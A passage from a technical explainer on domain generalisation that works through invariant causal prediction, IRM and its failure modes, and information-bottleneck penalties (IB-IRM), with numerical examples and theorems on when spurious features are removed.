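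The gain carried over to at least one real problem, detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from training, where ACTIR reached 77.7%, against 70.8% for ERM and 71.6% for IRM. ACTIR did worse than ERM when the training domains were photographs, paintings and cartoons and the test domain was sketches, at 62.1% against 65.4%. The authors suspect that the training domains were too similar for the method to learn that colour could change, since all of them were in colour and the sketches were not.

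## Why is invariance across the training domains not enough?

A training method can check whether a feature's relation to the label is stable across the training domains, but the relation also needs to hold in domains not seen during training. Several theorems guarantee that this stability carries over to new domains, but only under demanding conditions.

### Invariant causal prediction

The use of stability to find causes goes back to Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If domains differ only by interventions on variables other than $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes is the same in every domain. Their method, invariant causal prediction, searches for variables with this property:

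1. For every subset $S$ of the input variables, regress $Y$ on $S$ in each domain.
2. Reject $S$ if the coefficients or the residuals differ significantly between domains.
3. Return the variables that all the accepted subsets have in common.

In the chain $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, suppose the noise in $Y$ and in $X_2$ has variance 1, and $X_1$ has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The empty set is not invariant because the variance of $Y$ changes from 11 to 21. $\{X_2\}$ is not invariant because its coefficient changes from 0.917 to 0.955. $\{X_1\}$ is invariant, with coefficient 1, and so is $\{X_1,X_2\}$, with both coefficients equal to $\tfrac12$. The two invariant subsets share only $X_1$, which is the correct answer. A method that used both variables would fail in a new domain where the equation for $X_2$ changed.

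If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most $\alpha$, the set of true causes passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it passes, the intersection of all passing subsets contains only true causes, which proves the guarantee. However, the method can miss some causes, and with a single domain it returns nothing. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that it finds every direct cause if each input variable is the sole target of a suitable intervention in some domain. One extra domain is also enough if it changes the noise in all the input variables at once.

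*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) describes the stable subsets, under two conditions on the domains, as exactly those that contain all direct causes of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects. There are usually several, and the smallest is the set of direct causes, which is one argument for preferring a small invariant representation to a large one.

The search takes a lot of computation, since 30 variables already have about a billion subsets. The inputs must also be meaningful variables, which pixels are not. Finally, the noise in $Y$ must stay the same across domains, so the search rejects even $\{X_1\}$ in the original three-variable example, where the noise varies.

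### The IRM objective and its approximation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to avoid these problems by learning a representation instead of choosing a subset:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The outer level of the problem is to find an encoder $\Phi$ and a predictor $w$ with low total loss. The inner level requires that, with $\Phi$ fixed, no other predictor has lower loss than $w$ in any single domain. For squared error and cross-entropy, this constraint means that $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ is the same in every training domain where $h$ occurs. This guarantees sufficiency only for the average label, although for a binary label the average determines the whole distribution.

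Solving the inner problem at every training step is impractical. The approximation, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ output the prediction itself, fixes $w$ as multiplication by 1, and penalises the gradient with respect to that multiplier:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

If the gradient is zero, rescaling all the predictions slightly would not lower the loss in that domain. For squared error and a predictor $f$, the gradient is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fY]$.

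The three-variable example shows how the penalty works. For a linear predictor $f=aX_1+bX_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY]=\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2.$$

If this expression is zero at both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, the bracket and the leftover term $b^2$ must both be zero, so $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. Of these two solutions, $f=X_1$ has the lower loss, so IRM finds the causal predictor from two domains. The ERM predictor $\tfrac1{16}X_1+\tfrac{15}{16}X_2$ violates the condition only slightly, because its predictions are a little too large in one domain and a little too small in the other. Its training error is so much lower than that of $X_1$ that $X_1$ has the lower IRMv1 objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

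### The guarantee for linear regression

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for linear regression. They assume $Y=\gamma\cdot Z_1+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the invariant features $Z_1$. The learner observes only a $d$-dimensional linear mixture of $Z_1$ and spurious features $Z_2$, and a linear map can recover $Z_1$ from this mixture. If a linear representation of rank $r$ (one that keeps $r$ independent directions of the input) has the same optimal predictor in more than $d-r+d/r$ training domains, it has the same optimal predictor in every domain.

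The domains must also lie in "linear general position", which roughly means that each adds a constraint the others do not imply, so two random halves of one data set would not count as two domains.

With 20 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 12 domains and a representation of rank 1 needs more than 39. This requirement can be stricter than necessary. In simulations with ten causes and ten effects, Arjovsky and colleagues gave IRM only three domains, and it still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction. The theorem does not determine the solution's rank or what happens with too few domains, and it covers only regression. In classification, IRM can fail for a separate reason when the invariant features are fully informative.

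*Against All Likelihood* (2026) concludes from the three-variable example that pursuing invariance recovers the process that generates $Y$ in general, but this conclusion fails when a single variable is added.

### A spurious combination that looks invariant

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, give $Y$ two effects instead of one:

$$X_1:=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\quad Y:=X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\quad X_2:=Y+\mathcal N(0,10),\quad X_3:=Y+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2-\tfrac12).$$

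The training domains have $\sigma^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=2$. Neither effect is stable by itself. From the first domain to the second, the coefficient from regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ rises from 0.17 to 0.29, while the coefficient for $X_3$ falls from 0.80 to 0.73. Because they move in opposite directions, a weighted sum can cancel the change. Let

$$X'=X_3+\frac{X_2}{\sqrt{20}}=cY+\text{noise},\qquad c=1+\frac1{\sqrt{20}}\approx1.224.$$

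The noise in $X'$ has variance $(\sigma^2-\tfrac12)+\tfrac{10}{20}=\sigma^2$. Since $Y$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, the coefficient from regressing $Y$ on $X'$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2c}{2\sigma^2c^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{2c}{2c^2+1}\approx0.61.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ cancels, so the coefficient is the same in both training domains. (The first version of the paper mistakenly gives $20/(30+\sqrt{20})\approx0.58$.) $X'$ is a pseudo-invariant feature. It consists entirely of effects of $Y$, but it passes the same test as the cause $X_1$ and predicts $Y$ better.

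The best predictor from $X_1$ and $X'$ together weights them by $1/(1+c^2)\approx0.40$ and $c/(1+c^2)\approx0.49$. These weights are also the same in both domains. The last column below gives the error in a new domain with $\sigma^2=1$ in which $X_3$ depends on $-Y$ instead of $Y$.

| Predictor | Squared error, $\sigma^2=1$ | Squared error, $\sigma^2=2$ | Squared error, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
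| $X_1$ | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| $0.61X'$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.73 |
| $0.40X_1+0.49X'$ | 0.40 | 0.80 | 3.11 |

IRM selects the third predictor. With weights $b_2$ and $b_3$ on $X_2$ and $X_3$, the leftover term in the earlier calculation becomes $10b_2^2-\tfrac12b_3^2$. Unlike the earlier term $b^2$, which is zero only when $b=0$, this is zero whenever $b_3=\pm\sqrt{20}\,b_2$, and the plus sign gives $X'$. Among the linear predictors that satisfy the constraint in both domains, $0.40X_1+0.49X'$ has the lowest training error. In the new domain, its error is higher than 2, the error of always predicting zero.

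The harm from using $X'$ depends on which new domains occur. If they differed from the training domains only in $\sigma^2$, the coefficients on $X_1$ and $X'$ would never change, and using $X'$ would be the better choice. $X'$ is pseudo-invariant only because the equation for $X_3$ is the same in every training domain but changes in some of the domains we want to generalise to.

### How many domains rule such features out?

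Li and colleagues also prove a general proposition. Suppose that there are $n$ spurious features, and let the vector $z_i\in\mathbb R^n$ describe them in training domain $i$, for instance by their average values among the cows. If there are $D\le n$ training domains and the vectors $z_1,\dots,z_D$ are linearly independent, then some vector $\phi$ satisfies

$$\phi^\top z_1=\phi^\top z_2=\dots=\phi^\top z_D\neq0.$$

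To prove this, let $A$ be the $D\times n$ matrix whose rows are the vectors. The rows are linearly independent, so $A$ has rank $D$ and maps $\mathbb R^n$ onto $\mathbb R^D$. Some $\phi$ therefore solves $A\phi=(1,\dots,1)^\top$, and this $\phi$ gives the value 1 in every training domain.

For example, let $z_1=(3,1)$ and $z_2=(1,2)$. Then $\phi=(\tfrac15,\tfrac25)$ gives 1 in both domains. In a new domain with $z_3=(1,-1)$ it gives $-\tfrac15$, which has the wrong sign. Adding that domain to the training set would rule the combination out, because three equations in two unknowns usually have no solution.

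Equal averages do not ensure that the same classifier is optimal in every domain, because the best weight on a feature also depends on its noise. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) account for this noise in a Gaussian model of classification. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. The invariant features $z_c$ have mean $y\mu_c$ and the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ have mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ and the noise variance $\sigma_e^2$ vary between domains. The learner receives a function of both sets of features, with unlimited data from $E$ training domains.

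If a single feature has mean $\pm m$ and variance $v$, its best weight is $2m/v$. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore look for a unit vector $p$ that satisfies $p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ with the same constant $\tilde\mu$ in every training domain. The best weight on $p\cdot z_e$ is then $2\tilde\mu$ in all of these domains. Such a $p$ exists if $E\le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent.

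When the observed input is a linear function of the features and $E>d_e$, every non-trivial linear solution of the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If instead $E\le d_e$, the IRM optimum always uses some of them. A predictor that uses only spurious features can even satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every training domain where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ exceeds $\lVert\mu_c\rVert/\sigma_c$ and the classes are not too unbalanced. Standard image benchmarks often have fewer than five training domains, as Li and colleagues note, but photographs probably vary in far more than five irrelevant ways.

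The variety of the training domains matters more than their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the domains do not vary the right nuisance factors. Even a hundred collections of colour photographs would not show whether a feature stays invariant in black-and-white sketches.

### Non-linear models

When the input is a non-linear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that looks invariant in training and fails elsewhere. They draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each class in each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all the examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor behaves like ERM.

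On the training data, this solution is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. In the simplified theorem, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most $\exp(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8)$, where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$, that is about 3 in 100 trillion. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of this share. But if the spurious features in a new domain are far enough from all the training means, nearly every example in that domain falls outside the balls. If the relation between the spurious features and the label is also reversed strongly enough, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that is usually tiny.

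The theorem shows that such a solution exists and that the objective hardly penalises it, but not that gradient descent would find it. It would be odd for a network to change how it makes predictions at the edge of its training data. Still, an objective computed only from training data can't rule out a failure on inputs unlike any in that data. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several variants of IRM, including one that penalises the variance of the loss across domains.

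### The gap between the penalty and invariance

IRMv1 has a further weakness even when the training domains are varied enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three methods that papers often call IRM. Full IRM allows any function $w$ on top of the representation. Linear IRM allows only linear $w$, which amounts to requiring the IRMv1 gradient to be exactly zero. IRMv1 only penalises the gradient. Every predictor that satisfies full IRM also satisfies linear IRM, but the reverse is false.

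The counterexample reduces each Coloured MNIST image to two bits, its shape $X_1$ and its colour $X_2$. Each bit is $1$ or $-1$, as is the label $Y$. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every domain. Colour disagrees with the label in a share $\beta$ of cases, where $\beta$ is 20% in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Shape therefore predicts the label better than colour even in training, unlike in the original data set.

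Let $u$ be the prediction when shape and colour are both $1$, and $v$ the prediction when shape is $1$ and colour is $-1$. Reversing both inputs reverses the prediction. For squared error, the gradient is zero when

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)u^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)v^2=(0.9-\beta)u+(\beta-0.1)v.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if the equation holds for two values of $\beta$, it holds for all of them. The equation has four solutions. One is $u=v=0$, and another is $u=v=0.8$, which uses only shape. The other two have the values 0.956 and 0.294 in either order, and both use colour. Rescaling the predictions of these two solutions would not help in any domain, but the solutions are not invariant, because the average label given the prediction changes with $\beta$.

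| Predictor | Loss in training domain 1 | Loss in training domain 2 | Loss in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM ($u=v=0.8$) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM ($u=0.956$, $v=0.294$) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM picks a colour-dependent solution because it has the lowest training loss of the four. Adding any number of training domains with $\beta$ below 0.28 doesn't change the choice. Increasing $\lambda$ makes matters worse by moving IRMv1 away from ERM and towards this solution. This harms the confidence of the predictions but not their accuracy, because the first three predictors all follow the sign of $X_1$ and classify 90% of test examples correctly.

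With real networks on Coloured MNIST images, the failure was milder than the calculation implies. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original version, and had about the same test loss as ERM on the version with these error rates.

Kamath and colleagues also show that full IRM can choose the wrong predictor even when it identifies the invariant ones correctly. In their example, $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both invariant in all domains. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$ and depends on the domain. The second loss varies because invariance fixes what a feature value predicts about the label, but not how often informative values occur. If $\theta$ is negative in every training domain, IRM picks the second predictor, whose loss can approach 0.50 in other domains, which is no better than always predicting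 zero.

When domains vary with a parameter, invariance across the training domains can be enough if the distribution depends on the parameter analytically, because the behaviour of an analytic function on a small interval determines it everywhere. With finitely many possible inputs, almost any two training domains are then enough for full IRM. If the dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough to identify which predictors are invariant everywhere, because the dependence can change just outside the range they cover.

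This is consistent with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because the settings differ. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so an accidental match between two domains is unlikely. With continuous features, weights such as $1/\sqrt{20}$ can produce an exact match. For infinite input spaces, Kamath and colleagues also need infinitely many training domains.

All these results assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, every correlation differs slightly from its true value, so probably no useful predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates of a solvable two-bit problem by at most half a percentage point, linear IRM returned the zero predictor. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar collapse in practice. On one version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 with one optimiser had a training and test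 loss of 0.69, the same as constantly guessing 50%. A second optimiser lowered the training loss to 0.62, but the test loss was still 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a reference model.

### Maximal invariant predictors

One response is to state when an invariant predictor is the right goal. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition they call controllability. For every possible domain $e$, there must be another possible domain $\tilde e$ in which the invariant feature $h(X)$ behaves as in $e$ but the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In their example, a studio could reproduce the wind and light from a photograph of a dog on grass, but with a plain green screen behind the dog. The dog would look the same, and the background would not help predict the label.

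The reasoning takes one line. Let $f^*=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h(X)]$ and let $f$ be any competitor. Then

$$R^e(f^*)=R^{\tilde e}(f^*)\le R^{\tilde e}(f)\le\max_{e'}R^{e'}(f).$$

The equality holds because $h(X)$ and $Y$ behave the same way in both domains. The first inequality holds because no predictor has a lower risk than $f^*$ in the studio. Since this is true for every $e$, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than $f^*$. The argument fails if the set of possible domains is too narrow. If animals are always photographed in their natural habitats, the background is useful and a predictor should use it.

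Among several invariant features, Koyama and Yamaguchi recommend the most informative, which leads to the maximal invariant predictor:

$$\max_h\ I(Y;h(X))\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(Y\mid h(X),e)=P(Y\mid h(X))\ \text{ for all } e.$$

They tested the idea on an extended Coloured MNIST in which a blue channel indicates whether the usual labelling rule is reversed. Predicting from digit shape alone gives 25% accuracy in the worst domain, so a good predictor must combine shape with the blue channel. Their algorithm penalises differences between domains in the gradient of the loss with respect to all the network's weights. It reached 59.4%, against 43.0% for IRM and 17.6% for ERM. It worked only when each training step used the full data set, so they could not apply it to larger image collections.

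The theorem requires invariance over all possible domains, but an algorithm can check only the training domains. When invariance is checked only there, maximising information favours pseudo-invariant features. In the Gaussian model with $E\le d_e$, adding the pseudo-invariant feature $p\cdot z_e$ to the invariant features keeps $P(Y\mid h(X),e)$ the same across the training domains and increases $I(Y;h(X))$.

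### Conditional-independence constraints

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, add a constraint to IRM instead. Like ACTIR, their method learns a second representation $\Psi$ for the unstable features. It requires that $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ be independent given the label within each domain, and that together they keep all the input's information about the label. The IRM constraint alone allows $\Phi$ to omit some of the causes, and these requirements are partly meant to prevent that. They state a theorem that $\Phi$ then recovers exactly the causal features.

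The proof assumes that if $\Phi$ contained any effect of the label, the label and the domain would be dependent given $\Phi$. A pseudo-invariant feature violates this assumption in the training domains. In the Gaussian model, for example, $\Phi$ can contain $z_c$ and $p\cdot z_e$, while $\Psi$ contains the components of $z_e$ orthogonal to $p$. The noise is independent across directions, so $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are independent given the label, and together they contain every feature. All the constraints hold in training even though $\Phi$ is partly spurious, so the extra constraint doesn't remove the need for enough varied domains.

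An independence penalty may still help in practice. On Coloured MNIST, Salaudeen and Koyejo report a worst-domain accuracy of 53.0%, compared with about 10% for ERM, IRM and four other methods. That is a large gain in stability, but it is only slightly better than guessing and far below the attainable 75%. On photographs, paintings and cartoons rearranged so that style misleads the classifier, the version that penalised a simple covariance reached 62.3% in the worst domain, compared with 37.7% for the best competitor. A version with a more general measure of dependence reached only 35.1%, so the result depends heavily on how one estimates independence.

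Li and colleagues instead penalise $I(X;Z)$, because they reason that pseudo-invariant features are redundant once the representation contains the causal ones. These features are not redundant in their own regression example, where adding $X'$ to $X_1$ cuts the error by 60% and $X'$ alone has half the error of $X_1$ alone. A preference for less information therefore gives no obvious reason to keep the cause and drop the effects.

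## When does minimising information provably remove spurious features?

In many classification tasks, unlike in Li and colleagues' regression example, the spurious features are redundant. Someone who can see the cow in a photograph learns nothing more about the label "cow" from the grass. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in such classification tasks an information penalty can remove spurious features that IRM keeps.

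### The information bottleneck

The penalty goes back to *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999). The paper defines the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a chosen second variable, so the relevant features don't have to be listed in advance. For example, a transcript of a sound recording takes far fewer bits and keeps everything relevant if the second variable is the words spoken, but it loses most of the relevant information if that variable is the speaker's identity.

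For an input $X$, a label $Y$ and a representation $Z$, the objective is

$$\min_{p(z\mid x)}\ I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much compression to give up for information about the label. At $\beta=0$ the best encoder maps every input to a single point, and as $\beta$ grows the encoder keeps more and more detail. Tishby and colleagues show that the best encoder satisfies

$$p(z\mid x)\ \propto\ p(z)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\,]\big),$$

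where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The encoder therefore treats two inputs alike if they imply the same label probabilities. If a cow on grass and a cow on sand both have the label "cow" with certainty, they get the same code, and the background is lost. This happens without any comparison between domains.

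Most neural networks use a deterministic encoder, which always gives the same $Z$ for the same $X$. Then $H(Z\mid X)=0$, and

$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X)=H(Z),$$

so lowering the entropy of the representation lowers its information about the input by the same amount. For a random encoder the two quantities differ. An encoder that ignores $X$ and tosses a coin has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about $X$. Tishby and colleagues accordingly remark that the entropy of $Z$ is not normally the quantity to minimise. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, minimise it anyway, because they care about the cost of storing $Z$. The solution they derive is a deterministic encoder, since randomness adds to the entropy and brings no benefit.

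*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) notes that the entropy version usually assumes a discrete $Z$. For continuous variables, entropy is replaced by the differential entropy $h(Z)=-\int p(z)\ln p(z)\,dz$, which has no lower limit. Halving every value of $Z$ lowers it by $\ln 2$, so an encoder could reduce the penalty indefinitely by shrinking its output, without discarding any information. Ahuja and colleagues prevent this in their theory by adding a little independent noise $\kappa$ to the output and setting a minimum size for the weights. With the noise, minimising entropy is again equivalent to minimising mutual information, because $I(X;Z+\kappa)=h(Z+\kappa)-h(\kappa)$ and $h(\kappa)$ is constant.

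### A redundant spurious feature

The simplest example in the paper has two binary features. The invariant feature $X_{\text{inv}}$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals it. The spurious feature $X_{\text{spu}}$ agrees with $X_{\text{inv}}$ with probability $p^e$, which varies between training domains but always exceeds one half. The table uses $p^e = 0.9$ and gives entropies in nats, which use the natural logarithm (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

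| Features kept | Entropy | Lowest possible training error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $0.69+0.33=1.02$ | 0% |
| $X_{\text{inv}}$ | 0.69 | 0% |
| $X_{\text{spu}}$ | 0.69 | 10% |

Of the two options with no training error, the penalty selects the one that keeps only the invariant feature, because it has lower entropy. The method also needs a limit on training error, because minimising entropy alone would not rule out $X_{\text{spu}}$, whose entropy is also 0.69 nats.

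ERM and IRM have no reason to prefer the second row to the first. Consider the linear classifiers that predict 1 when

$$w_{\text{inv}}X_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}X_{\text{spu}}\ \ge\ \tfrac12(w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}).$$

Every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}}>|w_{\text{spu}}|$ classifies all four feature combinations correctly. It therefore has zero error in every training domain, and since no other classifier can do better in any of them, it satisfies the IRM constraint. Adding more training domains, even infinitely many, does not help.

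With weights of 1 on $X_{\text{inv}}$ and 0.5 on $X_{\text{spu}}$, the threshold is 0.75. Reversing the correlation in a new domain does no harm, because the classifier is right on every combination of 0s and 1s. But if $X_{\text{spu}}$ takes the new value 2, such as for a background greener than any in training, an example with $X_{\text{inv}}=0$ scores 1 and gets the wrong label. If $X_{\text{spu}}$ can take any value in new domains, only classifiers with $w_{\text{spu}}=0$ are safe.

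The penalty also works when applied to the classifier's score instead of the features. With weights 1 and 0.5, the score takes four values and its entropy is 1.02 nats. With $w_{\text{spu}}=0$, it takes two values and its entropy is 0.69 nats.

### When compression selects the wrong feature

In another example the penalty does harm. Write $a\oplus b$ (exclusive or, XOR) for the variable that is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. Let

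$$Y:=X_1\oplus X_2\oplus N,\qquad X_{\text{spu}}:=Y\oplus V^e,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair coin tosses and together form the invariant features. The noise $N$ flips the label with the same probability in every domain, and $V^e$ flips the spurious copy of the label with a probability that varies.

Suppose these probabilities take their Coloured MNIST values, 25% for $N$ and 10% or 20% for $V^e$. The invariant pair then has an entropy of 1.39 nats and an error of 25%, while $X_{\text{spu}}$ has an entropy of 0.69 nats and an average error of 15%, so compression and training error both favour the spurious feature. An encoder that could compute $X_1\oplus X_2$ would need only 0.69 nats for it, which ties the entropies, but the training error would still favour $X_{\text{spu}}$.

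Comparing domains does reveal the problem, as it does for colour in Coloured MNIST, so IRM rejects $X_{\text{spu}}$. The invariant pair passes.

A last example needs both principles. It has one invariant feature and two spurious ones:

$$Y:=X_{\text{inv}}\oplus N,\qquad X_a:=X_{\text{inv}}\oplus V,\qquad X_b:=Y\oplus W^e.$$

$X_a$ is a noisy copy of the invariant feature, and $X_b$ is a noisy copy of the label. Let $N$ flip 25% of cases, $V$ flip 10%, and $W^e$ flip 10% in one training domain and 20% in the other.

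| Features kept | Invariant across the training domains? | Training error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{\text{inv}}$ | Yes | 25% | 0.69 |
| $X_{\text{inv}}$ and $X_a$ | Yes | 25% | 1.02 |
| $X_a$ | Yes | 30% | 0.69 |
| $X_b$, alone or with others | No | 15% | 0.69 or more |

The invariance constraint rules out $X_b$, which ERM would use. A 25% limit on training error rules out using $X_a$ alone. Only entropy separates $X_{\text{inv}}$ from the pair that includes $X_a$, so IRM without an entropy penalty may keep $X_a$ and fail when the range of $X_a$ changes.

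Ahuja and colleagues combine the three requirements in one objective:

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \sum_e h^e(w\cdot\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_e R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\le r^{\text{th}},\qquad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R^e(\tilde w\cdot\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training domains, $h^e$ is the entropy of the output in domain $e$, and $r^{\text{th}}$ is the highest acceptable average loss. This method, IB-IRM, picks the predictor with the least entropy among the invariant ones whose average training loss is at most $r^{\text{th}}$. Dropping the invariance constraint gives IB-ERM.

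### Fully and partially informative invariant features

The examples differ in whether the spurious features add anything to the invariant ones. The invariant features $\Phi^*(X)$ are fully informative if

$$Y\perp X\mid\Phi^*(X)\quad\text{in every domain},$$

which means that someone who knows them learns nothing more about the label from the rest of the input. They are partially informative if this fails in at least one domain. $X_{\text{inv}}$ is fully informative in the two-feature example. In the XOR example the invariant pair is only partially informative, because $X_{\text{spu}}$ helps to show whether the noise flipped the label.

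Label noise alone does not determine whether shape is fully informative. In the original Coloured MNIST, colour is copied from the label after the random flip, so it carries information about the flip and shape is only partially informative. If colour were copied from the digit group before the flip, shape would be fully informative despite the same 25% noise.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most data sets with human labels have fully informative invariant features. People label a digit by its shape, whatever the colour of the ink. When the animal in a photograph is blurred, however, people may guess the label from the background. If they are right, much of the evidence for IRM comes from an unusual case, the original Coloured MNIST.

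The same paper also uses covariate-shift Coloured MNIST, a version in which shape is fully informative about the label, and calls the original version anti-causal. Ahuja and others had earlier found that IRM did far better than ERM on the anti-causal version but no better on the covariate-shift version.

### Why classification needs support overlap

The theorems use a linear model of classification:

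$$Y:=\mathbf 1[\,w^*\!\cdot Z_{\text{inv}}\ge 0\,]\oplus N,\qquad X:=S(Z_{\text{inv}},Z_{\text{spu}}).$$

The label depends on which side of a hyperplane the invariant features lie on, and the noise $N$ flips it with a fixed probability $q<\tfrac12$, independently of all the features. The invertible matrix $S$ mixes the features into the observed input, so the learner doesn't see them separately. New domains may change the distribution of the features but not the labelling rule.

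The support of a feature is the set of values it can take. Support overlap for the invariant features means that every value they take in a new domain already occurred in some training domain:

$$\mathcal Z^e_{\text{inv}}\subseteq\bigcup_{e'\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}}\mathcal Z^{e'}_{\text{inv}}\quad\text{for all } e\in\mathcal E_{\text{all}}.$$

The overlap requirement can also apply to the spurious features, or to both jointly. Overlap still allows the frequencies to change. In the two-feature example, a domain where the features agree in 10% of cases instead of 90% satisfies joint overlap, but a domain with $X_{\text{spu}}=2$ violates it.

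Theorem 2 of the paper states that, without overlap for the invariant features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee good performance in new domains. This is because several labelling rules then fit the training data equally well. The theorem assumes that these features are bounded in training and that a gap separates the two classes, so $|w^*\!\cdot z|\ge c>0$ for every training value $z$.

For example, let $w^*=(1,0)$, and suppose that every training point lies within 10 of the origin and at least 1 from the boundary. The tilted rule $w'=(1,0.05)$ changes each training score by at most 0.5, so no training label changes. But at the new point $(-1,30)$, the original rule gives a score of $-1$ and the tilted rule gives $0.5$. Either could be the true rule, so an algorithm that labels this point correctly in one case labels it incorrectly in the other. The result also covers partially informative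 features.

Linear regression does not have this problem. Its training labels are the values of $w^*\!\cdot Z_{\text{inv}}$ plus noise, so even a slight tilt makes predictions worse on the training data. Classification labels show only which side of the boundary each point is on. This is why the IRM guarantee for regression allows features to take entirely new values, while classification needs a further assumption.

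Support overlap is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, replace it with the weaker condition that every linear rule on the invariant features that is optimal on the pooled training data must also be optimal in the new domain. For example, if a single invariant feature was always $-1$ or $1$ in training, a new value of 3 violates support overlap, but every threshold that separates the training values also classifies it correctly.

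### When ERM and IRM are enough

Theorem 3 describes how ERM and IRM behave when overlap holds for the invariant features. It still assumes a gap between the classes, and that both the invariant and spurious features are bounded in training.

If the features overlap jointly, meaning that every combination of invariant and spurious features in a new domain also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both succeed. An optimal classifier has the minimum error $q$ in every training domain, so it agrees with the true rule at every point that can occur there. It therefore also agrees with the true rule in new domains, even if it puts weight on spurious features.

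It would not be enough for the training and test data to overlap in each kind of feature separately. If every cow in training stood on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that used only the background would make no errors in training. It would then misclassify a cow on sand, even though both cows and sand had appeared in training.

If the spurious features can take new values, ERM and IRM both fail, in the sense that their optimal solutions include bad classifiers. As with the tilted rule, a small enough weight on a spurious feature changes no training prediction, so a classifier with that weight remains optimal. A large enough value of the feature in a new domain then changes the prediction. The theorem does not determine which optimal solution training would reach.

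### What the penalty adds

The first part of Theorem 4 covers fully informative invariant features. It keeps the gap and the overlap for invariant features, allows spurious features to take any value in new domains, and assumes that in training

$$Z_{\text{spu}}=AZ_{\text{inv}}+W^e,$$

where $A$ is a matrix and $W^e$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of $Z_{\text{inv}}$. With $r^{\text{th}}=q$, every solution of IB-ERM and of IB-IRM succeeds, while ERM and IRM fail.

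To prove this, take a classifier that puts weights $\Phi_{\text{spu}}\ne0$ on the spurious features. Its score is

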